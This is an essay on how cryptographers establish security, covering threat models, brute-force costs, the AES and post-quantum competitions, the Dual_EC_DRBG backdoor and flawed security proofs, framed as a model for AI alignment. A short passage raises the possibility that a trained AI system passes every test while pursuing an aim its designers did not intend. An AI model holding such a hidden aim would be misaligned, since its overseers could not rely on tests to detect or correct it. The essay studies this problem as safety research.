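# Cryptography as a model for AI alignment

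## What does it mean for a cipher to be secure?

Cryptography is the design of methods that protect information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. It was once used mostly by governments and is now built into phones, bank cards and web browsers. Cryptographers have an unusually demanding standard for security, under which a design must withstand an intelligent attacker who knows how it works and has years to study it. Some AI safety researchers have held up cryptography as a model for their own field, so it matters exactly what cryptographers' claims of security cover and leave out.

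A *cipher* is a method that turns readable text (the plaintext) into unreadable text (the ciphertext) and back again. Both directions need a *key*, a secret string of bits that sender and receiver share. Cash machines encrypt PINs and online shops encrypt card numbers, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted in *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security* (2001). The new standard was a cipher called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

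A *hash function* turns any input, whether a word or a whole film, into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. It needs no key, and if the function is good, nobody can work back from the hash to the input. Websites use hash functions to check passwords. A site stores only the hash of each password, hashes whatever the user types at the next login, and compares the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the advantage over encryption in MIRI's 2017 fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. If the site encrypted its password file instead, it would have to keep the decryption key somewhere, and a thief who could read the file could perhaps read the key too.

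A *digital signature* shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer holds a private key that makes signatures, and everyone else can have the matching public key, which only checks them. A phone runs this check on a software update before installing it. In practice the signer signs the file's hash, so two files with the same hash would share a signature. Cryptographers call this a *collision*. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but a good hash function makes them too hard to find.

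### What the attacker knows

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists the six requirements it set out for a cipher system. Some are dated, such as the requirement that the system suit the telegraph. The second, now a foundation of the field, is that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. In its modern form, *Kerckhoffs's principle* holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography its mathematical theory, expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

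Any secret may leak, and the main argument for the principle is that a key is easier to replace than a design. Two people can agree on a new key in moments, but a design is built into every device already sold, and anyone who buys one can take it apart. The principle does not require designers to publish, but publishing should not weaken the cipher. A designer who is nervous about publishing has reason to suspect that the cipher's security depends on keeping the design secret.

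Knowing the system is only part of what an attacker may have. Cryptographers write down the rest in a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The weakest attacker they consider sees ciphertext and nothing else. That was enough against old ciphers that swapped each letter for another, because the common letters stayed common. The Rutgers University *Computer Security/Lecture Notes* describe how modern ciphers, properly used, resist this by producing output that looks statistically random. Stronger attackers have more to work with:

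- In a *known-plaintext attack*, the attacker holds some matching pairs of plaintext and ciphertext but did not choose them. Such pairs are easy to come by, since many files and messages open with a predictable header.
- In a *chosen-plaintext attack*, the attacker picks texts and sees how they encrypt, perhaps by sending a message that the victim's server will encrypt and pass on.
- In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the attacker submits ciphertexts and learns something about how they decrypt. Sometimes that is no more than whether the server returned an error.

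A cipher can resist the first of these attacks and fail against the last, so calling it "secure" without specifying the attack is not very informative. Security also depends on the attacker's goal. The most ambitious goal is to recover the key, but an attacker may only need to read or forge a single message.

### Counting the work

An attacker who has a plaintext and its ciphertext can try every key until one fits. This attack, called brute force, works against any cipher with a key of ordinary length. Designers defend against it by allowing too many keys to try, which is practical because each extra bit of key length doubles the number.

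The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys, so there were 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, announced a machine that tried more than 88 billion keys a second and had cost under $250,000 to build. At that speed, trying every key takes about nine and a half days. On average an attacker finds the right key halfway through, after a little under five days. *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (Dr. Dobb's, 1998) gave the average as 4.5 days. In the public contest that it won, the machine was lucky and found the key in only 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

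The same division works for longer keys:

| Number of keys to try | Time for one machine at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|
| 2^56 | 9.5 days |
| 2^64 | 6.6 years |
| 2^80 | 435,000 years |
| 2^120 | about 5 × 10^17 years |
| 2^128 | about 1.2 × 10^20 years |

A faster machine hardly helps with the bottom row. NIST imagined one that could find a DES key in a second and estimated that it would need about 149 trillion years to find a 128-bit key. The universe is about 14 billion years old. The 128-bit key has 72 more bits than the DES key, so the search would take about 2^72 seconds, which matches NIST's estimate.

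In the middle rows, however, the years needed on one machine can mislead, because a brute-force search can be divided perfectly among many machines. *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* (Valsorda, 2026) gives the example of a 64-bit key and a processor that needs five nanoseconds per try. One processor would take nearly 3,000 years, while 65,536 processors sharing the keys would do the same total work in a little over 16 days. Cryptographers therefore measure an attack by the number of operations it needs rather than the time it takes. A scheme has *n bits of security* when the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, as defined in NIST's glossary entry for *security strength*. The table shows why NIST no longer regards 80 bits as enough, since a million copies of a 1998 machine would get through 2^80 keys in about five months.

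Quantum computers change this sum less than people often suppose. A quantum method called Grover's algorithm finds one key among N in roughly √N steps, which seems to cut a 128-bit key down to 64 bits of security. But the steps have to run one after another, and dividing the search among many machines throws away much of the gain. On Valsorda's estimate, breaking AES with a 128-bit key inside ten years would take some 140 trillion quantum circuits running side by side. (The public-key methods behind today's signatures are in real danger from a different quantum algorithm.)

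A cipher's key length sets the maximum bits of security it can have, and any attack faster than brute force lowers that number. For hash functions, the maximum against collisions is only half the output length, because an attacker can look for a match between any two of the inputs tried so far. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of inputs, so 2^128 inputs make about 2^255 pairs. A 256-bit hash therefore gives only 128 bits of security against collisions.

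### Broken on paper and broken in practice

Suppose a cryptographer finds an attack on a 128-bit cipher that takes 2^120 steps, 256 times fewer than brute force. Other cryptographers will call the cipher broken, even though the attack would take the EFF machine about 5 × 10^17 years.

Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2000) defines a break as any weakness that an attacker can exploit with less work than brute force. An attack counts even if it needs unrealistic amounts of storage, or more matching plaintext and ciphertext than anyone could collect, because it is still a "certificational weakness", which Schneier describes as evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

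Nobody has proved that AES has no attack faster than trying every key (some other schemes have a security reduction, a proof that ties their security to a hard mathematical problem). Users rely on the fact that many capable people have tried to find such an attack and failed. Even an impractical attack, such as one that takes 2^120 steps, matters because it shows that the design has a structure its makers did not account for, and nobody can predict how much the next paper will improve the attack. Ciphers scramble their input in repeated passes called rounds, and Schneier observes that most breaks start on a version with fewer rounds and reach the full cipher later, sometimes after years.

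A *theoretical break* is an attack that takes less computation than the cipher was designed to require, but still too much to carry out. A *practical break* is an attack that someone can carry out. A cipher can suffer a practical break without a theoretical one. The EFF machine broke DES by searching through its possible keys, without exploiting any flaw in the cipher, because 56-bit keys had become too short to prevent such a search.

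The number of steps is not always enough to tell which kind of break an attack is. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, cites MISTY1, an internationally standardised cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits. One attack on it takes 2^70 operations, which seems feasible for a wealthy attacker, but it also requires the encrypted form of every possible block, about 148 exabytes of ciphertext. An attacker with that much data could read any message by looking up its blocks, without finding the key.

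Aumasson thinks his colleagues take such numbers too seriously. He considers 2^200 operations as impossible as 2^256, and he proposes to grade attacks by what users should do about them. A cipher is "attacked" when an attack beats brute force but remains impractical, as in the 2^120 example, and users don't need to act. It is "wounded" when an attack needs around 2^100 operations, because further progress could make the attack practical and changing ciphers may be wise. It is "broken" when someone could realistically run the attack now or soon, at around 2^80 operations. His favourite example of overreaction is the hash function SHA-3. *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) recounts how its designers went from 18 rounds to 24 during a public competition after an attack that needed 2^1024 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). By November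 2025, no practical attack had worked on more than five rounds.

He has a point about SHA-3, whose extra rounds take up computing time on every device that runs it. His grades are a better guide to action than the single word "broken". But the strict usage gives cryptographers a warning while there is still time to respond, and they have good reason to want early warnings because they have no proofs that their ciphers are secure.

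### What random tests miss

Engineers learn very little about whether a product can withstand an attacker by trying it many times, which is how they usually gain confidence in it. MIRI's dialogue illustrates this with a calculation. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or about 8,000 bits, has 2^8,000 possible inputs, roughly 10^2,400. If a googol of them (10^100) make the program misbehave, the chance that a random input is bad is only one in 10^2,300. A tester who feeds in a billion random inputs every second should expect to wait about 10^2,291 seconds for the first failure.

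An attacker who understands the program reads its design, works out which conditions would make it fail, and builds an input that meets them. This may take him an afternoon. The only difference from testing the same program on random inputs is how the inputs are chosen.

A billion trials without a failure are good evidence that failures are rarer than about three in a billion, for inputs drawn the same way. For a bridge or a lift, that may be the figure that matters, because the loads from wind and passengers aren't chosen to cause a failure. But the figure is no guide to how often a system will fail when something is searching for its weak spot. Yudkowsky adds that the search need not be malicious, because any process that selects strongly for unusual outcomes will push a system into states its designers never pictured. People disagree about how far that describes AI systems.

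A secure cipher's output must look random, but that isn't enough. A weak cipher can pass statistical tests for randomness and still be broken by someone who knows its design.

### Alignment

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, including in situations they did not test. Most of the difficulty lies in those untested situations. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs on a large stock of examples look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Many different settings of those numbers would give outputs that look equally right on the same examples but differ elsewhere. When a system passes every test, the designers therefore cannot tell from the results alone whether it has the aim they wanted or another aim that happened to favour the same actions.

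Cryptographers and alignment researchers both have to vouch for how a system will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, where a single rare failure may be the one that matters. Cryptographers have settled methods for this. They assume that the enemy knows the design, state the threat model, prove what they can and invite years of public attack. It is still unclear whether alignment is similar enough to cryptography for those methods to work there.

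## How does a cipher earn trust before it is used?

Since the late 1990s, much of a cipher's record of failed attacks has come from public competitions, before anyone depends on the winner. NIST established this practice with its competition to replace DES.

### The AES competition

NIST announced its plan in January 1997 and published the formal call, *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard*, that September. It wanted a cipher that anyone in the world could use without paying royalties. Each team had to submit nearly everything an attacker would want, including a full specification and readable source code. It had to analyse its own design against known attacks and disclose any weak keys it knew of. It also had to estimate how much work breaking the cipher should take at each key size, which gave others a specific figure to beat. NIST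 also asked each team for any mathematical reasons it could give that the design hid no trapdoor, a weakness known only to its maker.

NIST accepted 15 candidates and introduced them in August 1998 at a conference in California. Fourteen of the designs were available beforehand, but the audience first saw Deutsche Telekom's Magenta on the day of its presentation. According to Schneier (1998) in *Twofish News*, six cryptographers at the conference wrote up an attack on Magenta within hours.

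Magenta has six rounds and splits its 128-bit key into two 64-bit halves. The first half controls rounds 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the second half controls only rounds 3 and 4. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues pointed out in *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (1998) that an attacker can therefore guess the first half by itself. For each guess, he can compute the first two rounds forwards and undo the last two, so that only the middle two rounds remain unknown.

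To check a guess at half of the key, the attacker picks a second plaintext that, if the guess is right, gives round 3 the same input as the first plaintext did. The same input must give the same output, so he works out both outputs from the ciphertexts and discards the guess if they differ. There are only 2^64 guesses to try, and finding the other half of the key afterwards takes no more work than that.

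Breaking Magenta's 128-bit key should have taken 2^128 steps. One attack needs up to 2^64 chosen plaintexts, or about 295 exabytes of text, so nobody could have used it to read a Magenta message in 1998. A second version needs only 2^33 known plaintexts (137 gigabytes) but takes 2^97 steps. Both breaks were theoretical, but they were enough to get the cipher rejected.

The other candidates had a longer trial. Over the following eight months cryptographers sent NIST 28 papers and 56 sets of comments. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, list major attacks on five of the fifteen:

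| Candidate | What the attackers reported |
|---|---|
| DEAL | The version with a 192-bit key is no stronger than the one with a 128-bit key |
| FROG | About one key in a billion is weak, and attacks on those keys take about 2^56 steps |
| HPC | One 128-bit key in 256 has about a billion equivalents that encrypt in exactly the same way |
| LOKI97 | Attacks work with about 2^56 known or chosen plaintexts |
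| Magenta | Attacks take 2^64 steps with chosen plaintexts, or 2^97 with known ones |

NIST itself checked the attacks on Magenta and LOKI97 and confirmed that HPC has equivalent keys. Four more candidates had less serious problems, some only in cut-down versions.

Many of the attackers had a stake in the outcome. Of the six people who broke Magenta, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen had helped design a rival candidate, Serpent, and Bruce Schneier and Niels Ferguson had helped design another, Twofish. A team that eliminated a competitor improved its own chances and could publish the result.

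It would have been hard to identify the weak candidates without attacking them. Three of the five weak candidates shared DES's general structure, which was among the oldest and best understood structures, while FROG and HPC used unusual ones. LOKI97 belonged to a family of ciphers that went back to 1989. Nechvatal and colleagues concluded that neither structure nor ancestry was a reliable guide to security. They gave slightly more weight to simplicity, because people can analyse a simple design more thoroughly in the time available.

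NIST chose five finalists in 1999: MARS, RC6, Serpent, Twofish and Rijndael, a design by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. After another round of public attempts to break them, NIST announced on 2 October 2000 that Rijndael would become AES (Flood, *The Advanced Encryption Standard*, 2000).

### Measuring the margin

Cryptanalysts usually start by attacking versions of a cipher with fewer rounds, so they can measure how far they still are from breaking the full cipher. The cipher's *security margin* is the gap in rounds between the full cipher and the longest version they can break faster than by brute force.

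Nechvatal and colleagues give the example of a cipher that needs 10 rounds to be secure and has 12, a margin of 20 per cent. But it is hard to know how many rounds a cipher needs. One method at the time took the number of rounds broken by the best known attack and added two to allow for future progress, which some cryptographers thought arbitrary. The alternative was to count only the rounds that somebody had broken. NIST wanted some margin on that stricter count, but otherwise let each team choose its own balance between security and speed. Serpent's designers used twice as many rounds as they believed necessary, and Serpent was the slowest of the five finalists.

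Rijndael had a smaller security margin. With a 128-bit key it has ten rounds, 43 per cent more than the seven that published attacks could break when NIST chose it. The seven-round attack was hardly usable, since it needed the encrypted form of nearly every possible block. In the more than twenty years since, researchers have found seven-round attacks that need fewer resources, but no attack on eight rounds that beats brute force by much.

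The best-known result on all ten rounds of AES-128 dates from 2011, when Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger reduced the work of finding a key to about 2^126 steps. Their method still tries every key but saves work by sharing calculations between them. By the strict definition this is a theoretical break, though few cryptographers call it one. Two years earlier, Alex Biryukov and Khovratovich had attacked the full AES-256 in about 2^100 steps. Their attack requires text encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen, which a well-built product never provides.

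This kind of margin measures only the attacks people have thought of. It is most informative when attacks improve one round at a time, as they have with AES, because users then get years of warning.

### SHA-3 and the post-quantum competition

Attacks on older hash functions alarmed NIST, so it used the same format to choose a new one. *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for a New Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (2007) drew 64 entries. NIST cut the field to 14 and then to five, and in 2012 it chose Keccak, now known as SHA-3, which Daemen had also helped to design.

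In 2016 NIST opened a larger competition for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but is meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. NIST needed signatures and methods for agreeing on keys, which are harder to design than ciphers like AES because part of the scheme has to be public without giving away the secret. It accepted 69 submissions and had narrowed them to fifteen by July 2020, but researchers broke two of those fifteen in 2022.

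Rainbow was one of three signature schemes among the finalists. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations in many variables. To check a signature, a computer puts the signature's values into the equations and checks whether they hold. Finding values that work is very hard for anyone who doesn't know how the signer built the equations. Rainbow, published in 2005, extended an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), whose equations all come out as zero on a secret set of inputs. To make the scheme more compact, Rainbow's designers added a second layer, which introduced a second secret set inside the first.

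Rainbow's extra layer gave an attacker more structure to exploit. Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, found that fixing one input at random turned part of the problem into linear equations, which are easy to solve. For the smallest version of Rainbow, the solutions included a member of the inner secret set about one time in sixteen. When they did, he could find that member by solving a much smaller quadratic problem than Rainbow was supposed to pose, then work out the rest of the key. SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* reports that the attack took 53 hours on a laptop, against a version meant to be as strong as a 128-bit key.

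*Improved Cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow* (Beullens, 2020) had been a warning. It rewrote the description of both schemes to make them easier for others to attack, and it presented two new attacks, one of which worked only on Rainbow. Beullens estimated that these attacks reduced the work of recovering a key by a factor of 2^17 for the smallest version of Rainbow and 2^53 for the next.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a key, was broken more suddenly. It was built on SIDH, a protocol from 2011. SIDH can be pictured as a vast network in which every junction is an elliptic curve (a type of equation much used in cryptography) and every road is a map from one curve to another. Two people start at the same public curve, and each takes a secret walk and announces where it ended. Working out a walk from its two ends is still hard. But to arrive at the same key, each person must also announce where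 the walk carried two reference points.

In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru recovered the walk from those extra points using a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 about objects made by gluing two curves together. The attacker guesses the first few steps of the walk, uses the guess and the published points to glue two curves, and follows the result through a chain of maps. If the guess was right, the object splits into two curves at the end, which almost never happens after a wrong guess. The attacker can confirm one piece of the secret this way before moving on to the next.

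Magenta's designers made the same kind of mistake. Brute force is hopeless only if an attacker can't tell a partly correct guess from a wrong one. An attacker could check half of Magenta's key separately, and could check SIKE's key almost digit by digit.

Before Castryck and Decru's attack, the best attack on the smallest version of SIKE would have taken around 2^108 steps on an ordinary computer. Theirs took 62 minutes on a single processor core. The largest version took 20 hours and 37 minutes, including about 14 hours to find the first 6 of the secret's 239 digits. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a smaller practice version, and Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, noted that the attack solved it in under five minutes. NIST had moved SIKE forward to a fourth round on 5 July 2022, less than four weeks before the attack appeared.

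The competition worked in both cases, since NIST had not yet made either scheme a standard. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA is for signatures. Both are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions alone. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. A fourth standard, for a lattice-based signature called FN-DSA, was still a draft in August 2026, according to Encryption Consulting (2026).

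Meanwhile, NIST has been running a separate contest since 2022 for more signature schemes, so that it depends less on lattices (The Quantum Insider, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round*, 2026). In May 2026 it dropped five candidates and kept nine for a third round that should last about two years. Only one of the nine, HAWK, is based on lattices (*NIST Narrows the Field*, 2026). UOV, the scheme Rainbow was built on, is still a candidate, as are three schemes derived from UOV. SQIsign, like SIKE, uses walks between elliptic curves, but it does not publish the extra points that made it possible to break SIKE. Its designers now use Kani's theorem to make it faster.

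### A standard with a suspected backdoor

NIST chooses some of its standards without a competition. In 2006 it published one that included a random-number generator called *Dual_EC_DRBG*. Programs use such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the output can often work out the keys. Kelsey (2014), in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, acknowledged on NIST's behalf that the design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications.

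The generator computes its output from two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and the standard listed the points without a proper explanation of where they came from. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained at a cryptography conference that whoever chose the points could have picked them so that a secret number linked one to the other. Anyone with that number could predict all later output after seeing about 32 bytes. Outsiders had no practical way to find the number or to learn whether anyone had kept it. The AES call had asked teams to argue that their ciphers contained no trapdoor, but nobody had made that argument for this generator.

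NIST left the generator in place for six more years. In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the NSA had planted a backdoor in it. NIST then told people to stop using it. About 70 government vendors were still using it, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST withdrew the generator in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence.

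Public scrutiny had found the flaw within about a year of publication, but the response failed. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reported that NIST's outside advisers concluded it had too little expertise of its own in some areas and had trusted the NSA too much. They also found that NIST had brushed aside concerns about the generator as early as 2006. Among other things, they urged NIST to document its decisions openly, involve more outside cryptographers and hold open competitions where appropriate (NIST, 2014).

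NIST published a draft of its revised procedures for comment in 2014, consulted again in 2015 and finalized them in March 2016. Lange had objected in *Comments on NISTIR 7977* that most of the draft only described how NIST already worked. Some of the lost trust was slow to return. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) found in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that the affair made some governments and companies more eager to write their own cryptographic standards.

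### What survival proves

The absence of known attacks on a cipher is good evidence of security only if people have tried hard to break it. In the AES competition that effort was uneven, and Nechvatal and colleagues mention that for some candidates nobody sent NIST any security analysis. The lack of known attacks on those ciphers may mean only that nobody tried. The evidence for AES itself is much stronger, because it has been about the most prestigious target in the field since 2000 and breaking it would make a young researcher famous.

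The record also omits attacks that are kept secret. An intelligence agency that found a practical attack on AES would gain far more by using it to read messages than by publishing it. When a large public effort finds nothing, a secret effort is less likely to have found much, since both start from the same published mathematics. This is fairly reassuring about AES, but less so about a scheme that only a few specialists have studied.

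A scheme's age can mislead in the same way. Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken, and SIDH, the idea behind SIKE, was 11. The main tool for the attack on SIDH was Kani's theorem, which was older than SIDH but came from a branch of geometry that cryptanalysts apparently didn't search. Once people with the right background looked, progress was quick. Castryck and Decru learned just before they posted their paper that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas. Years of attention from the right specialists are better evidence than years since publication, though they are much harder to count.

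Neither scheme had rounds that an attacker could remove, so neither had a security margin in the usual sense. The closest substitute was a set of attacks on weakened or misused versions. Castryck and Decru's conference slides (2023) list two such attacks on SIDH. One worked when the two secret walks had very different lengths, and the other when somebody reused a key without further protection. Neither attack applied to SIKE as its designers had submitted it, so a reader could take them either as early warnings or as proof that the real scheme was withstanding attack.

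AES is a poor basis for judging the whole method because it is the one that lasted. Five of the fifteen AES candidates suffered major attacks within eight months. In the post-quantum competition, fifteen schemes remained in July 2020 after two rounds of review, and two of them, Rainbow and SIKE, fell to attacks on ordinary computers within about two years. These numbers are too small to give a reliable failure rate, and AES has earned far more confidence since 2000 than Rainbow or SIKE ever had. Still, a scheme that does well in a competition seems to have a real chance of failing soon afterwards. NIST seems to agree, since it now wants a backup built on different mathematics for each job its lattice standards do.

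## What does a security proof guarantee?

AES by itself encrypts only a single 128-bit block. To protect a file or a web session, designers have to build a larger scheme around it, which can be insecure even if the cipher is secure. For example, if they encrypt each block of a file separately with the same key, identical plaintext blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks, so an eavesdropper can see which parts of the file repeat without breaking AES.

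Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, calls ciphers and similar building blocks primitives. He observes that attackers had broken many schemes built on DES and RSA (a widely used public-key method), although nobody had convincingly broken the primitives themselves. He describes designing a primitive as "more an art than a science". For a scheme built on a primitive, however, cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks the scheme could also break the primitive.

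### How a reduction works

A proof of this kind is a *security reduction*, and it starts from an exact definition of what breaking the scheme means. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the approach in the early 1980s for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The definition takes the form of a game between an attacker and a referee. Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, sets out the version that cryptographers expect a general-purpose scheme to withstand:

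1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker sends the referee any ciphertexts he likes and gets back their decryptions.
3. The attacker writes two messages of equal length. The referee picks one at random, encrypts it and hands over the result, known as the target.
4. The attacker may ask for more decryptions, of anything except the target.
5. The attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted.

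Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* is the distance between his chance of being right and one half. If he is right 51 per cent of the time, his advantage is 0.01. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. The game deliberately favours the attacker. He can request decryptions, which few servers would give a stranger, and he only has to tell two messages apart, which is much easier than reading an unknown one. A scheme that survives the game should therefore also survive many weaker attacks.

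The cryptographer then chooses a problem that people believe is hard. For RSA, the problem is to take a public key and a random number y and find the number that RSA encrypts to y. Suppose somebody has a program that wins the game. The cryptographer puts what Bellare calls a "wrapper" around it, a second program that acts as the referee. The wrapper receives y, works it into the target ciphertext, lets the attacking program play, and extracts the answer from what that program does. Anyone with a winning program could therefore solve the RSA problem, so if nobody can solve it, nobody can have such a program.

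Steps 2 and 4 are the difficult ones. A real referee decrypts with the private key, which the wrapper doesn't have (if it did, finding the answer would be trivial). The wrapper's replies must still look genuine, because a program that wins the real game may fail in a poor imitation of it.

Damgård points out in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* that even a correct reduction leaves two things open. First, nobody knows how to prove that RSA or any comparable problem is hard. Second, the solver that the reduction builds from an attack may be much slower than the attack itself. Suppose that an attack taking T steps yields a solution to the RSA problem in T² steps, and that solving the RSA problem takes at least 2^80 steps. The proof then guarantees only that T is at least 2^40, and an ordinary computer can perform that many steps. Cryptographers call a reduction *tight* when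 the solver is not much slower than the attack.

### A bound with numbers

Theorists at first stated their results in terms such as "negligible", which didn't tell an engineer how long a key should be or when to change it. In the 1990s Bellare and Phillip Rogaway began to prove bounds with actual numbers in them. They also covered schemes built from block ciphers, such as DES and AES, which earlier theorists had largely ignored. For many common ways of using a cipher with n-bit blocks, the result looks roughly like this:

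attacker's advantage ≤ ε + q²/2^(n+1)

Here q is the number of blocks encrypted under one key, and ε is the attacker's advantage in telling the cipher's output from random output. The second term accounts for chance matches between blocks and doesn't depend on the length of the key. As with hash collisions, it comes from counting pairs. There are about q²/2 pairs among q blocks, and two random blocks match with probability 1/2^n.

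| Block size | Blocks under one key | Amount of data | q²/2^(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2^17 | 1 MiB | 2^-31 |
| 64 bits | 2^32 | 32 GiB | 1/2 |
| 128 bits | 2^32 | 64 GiB | 2^-65 |
| 128 bits | 2^64 | 256 EiB | 1/2 |

In *cipher block chaining* (CBC), one of the oldest ways to encrypt a long message, a match between two ciphertext blocks reveals information about the plaintext. Before encrypting each plaintext block, CBC flips its bits wherever the previous ciphertext block has a 1. If two ciphertext blocks are equal, the inputs to the cipher that produced them were equal too. The eavesdropper can see the ciphertext blocks that went into those inputs, so he can work out which bits differ between the two plaintext blocks. If he already knows one of them, he can read the other.

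Cryptographers had known about this for years, but engineers tended to dismiss it because it leaks so little per gigabyte. The standards body ISO advised that a cipher with 64-bit blocks was safe for up to 2^32 blocks under one key. After that many blocks, the chance of a match is about 39 per cent, so the 1/2 in the table is slightly too high.

Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, turned the coincidence into a working attack, known as Sweet32. Its targets were two ciphers with 64-bit blocks: 3DES, which applies DES three times and still protected 1 to 2 per cent of secure web connections, and Blowfish, the default in the OpenVPN software. In their demonstration, code running in the victim's browser repeatedly sent a website the same request, which included the secret that kept the user logged in. The rest of the request was predictable,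 so a match between a secret block and a known one revealed eight bytes of the secret. They needed about 785 GB of traffic, which by the formula should contain a few hundred matches. Recovering a 16-byte secret took 19 hours against OpenVPN and 38 hours against 3DES.

The Sweet32 attack didn't contradict any proof. When blocks are 64 bits long, the proofs for CBC guarantee security only up to around 2^32 blocks under one key, and the affected products allowed far more traffic than that. Changing the key every megabyte would have let two computers exchange about a petabyte before matching ciphertext blocks became a serious risk.

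No one has proved that ε, the other term in the bound, is small for AES. Confidence in AES still rests on a record of failed attacks, as does confidence in SHA-2, the most widely used family of hash functions. The reduction lets cryptanalysts concentrate on AES instead of attacking every scheme built on it.

A security proof is more reassuring when it assumes that AES is secure than when it assumes that a new problem is hard. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists eleven cases in which a problem assumed to be hard turned out to be easier than its proposers thought, or not hard at all. One public-key scheme came with a claim of at least 80 bits of security and a reduction to a new problem about quadratic equations. Other researchers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one choice of parameters and 30 minutes for another.

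### Errors in the proof

With a given key, plain RSA always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext, so real systems add randomness first. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published a method for this called *OAEP*. It adds a run of zeros to the message, scrambles the result with a random value and two hash functions, and then applies RSA. The recipient undoes the scrambling and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

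Their proof treated the hash functions as *random oracles*. A random oracle is an imaginary black box that gives a fresh random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated. The wrapper runs the black box, so it sees every question the attacker asks. They argued that to make a ciphertext whose zeros come out right, an attacker must have asked the black box about the random value, so the wrapper can look through its list of questions and work out the message without the private key.

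Shoup found the gap in 2000. The target ciphertext also contains a random value, but the referee chose it, so the attacker never had to ask about it. If he can alter the target while keeping the same hidden value inside, he has a new valid ciphertext that doesn't match anything on the wrapper's list. A real referee would decrypt it, but the wrapper rejects it, so the imitation fails. Shoup also showed that no proof of the standard kind could close this gap for OAEP in general.

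By then OAEP was in the industry standard for RSA encryption. According to Bellare, RSA Corporation had adopted it because of the proof, after an attack on the previous method. OAEP with RSA could still be proved secure, because RSA has algebraic properties that allow a different proof. Shoup, who gave such a proof for a special case, remarks that OAEP with RSA turned out to be secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Others soon extended his proof, though with a looser bound.

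Users of *OCB2*, a scheme that encrypts a message and detects tampering at the same time, were less lucky. It appeared in 2004 with a security proof and became an ISO standard in 2009. In 2018, researchers found practical attacks on it and an error in the proof that nobody had noticed.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for important schemes, including OAEP, and seven of the ten first appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. They blame the field's publishing practices, in which cryptographers write to conference deadlines and put proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody knows how many other proofs have been carefully checked. But it suggests that a proof, like a cipher, needs years of scrutiny before anyone should rely on it.

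### What the model leaves out

In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for the method that Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. The two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. Both devices then display a six-digit number computed from the exchange, and the owner checks that the numbers match. If an intruder changes the points in transit, the numbers should not match.

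Lindell proved the security of a protocol slightly different from the one real Bluetooth devices used. His proof treated each point as a single indivisible object and used the whole point to compute the six-digit number, but real devices used only the x coordinates. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could leave both x coordinates alone and set both y coordinates to zero. The displayed numbers still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the intruder also knew.

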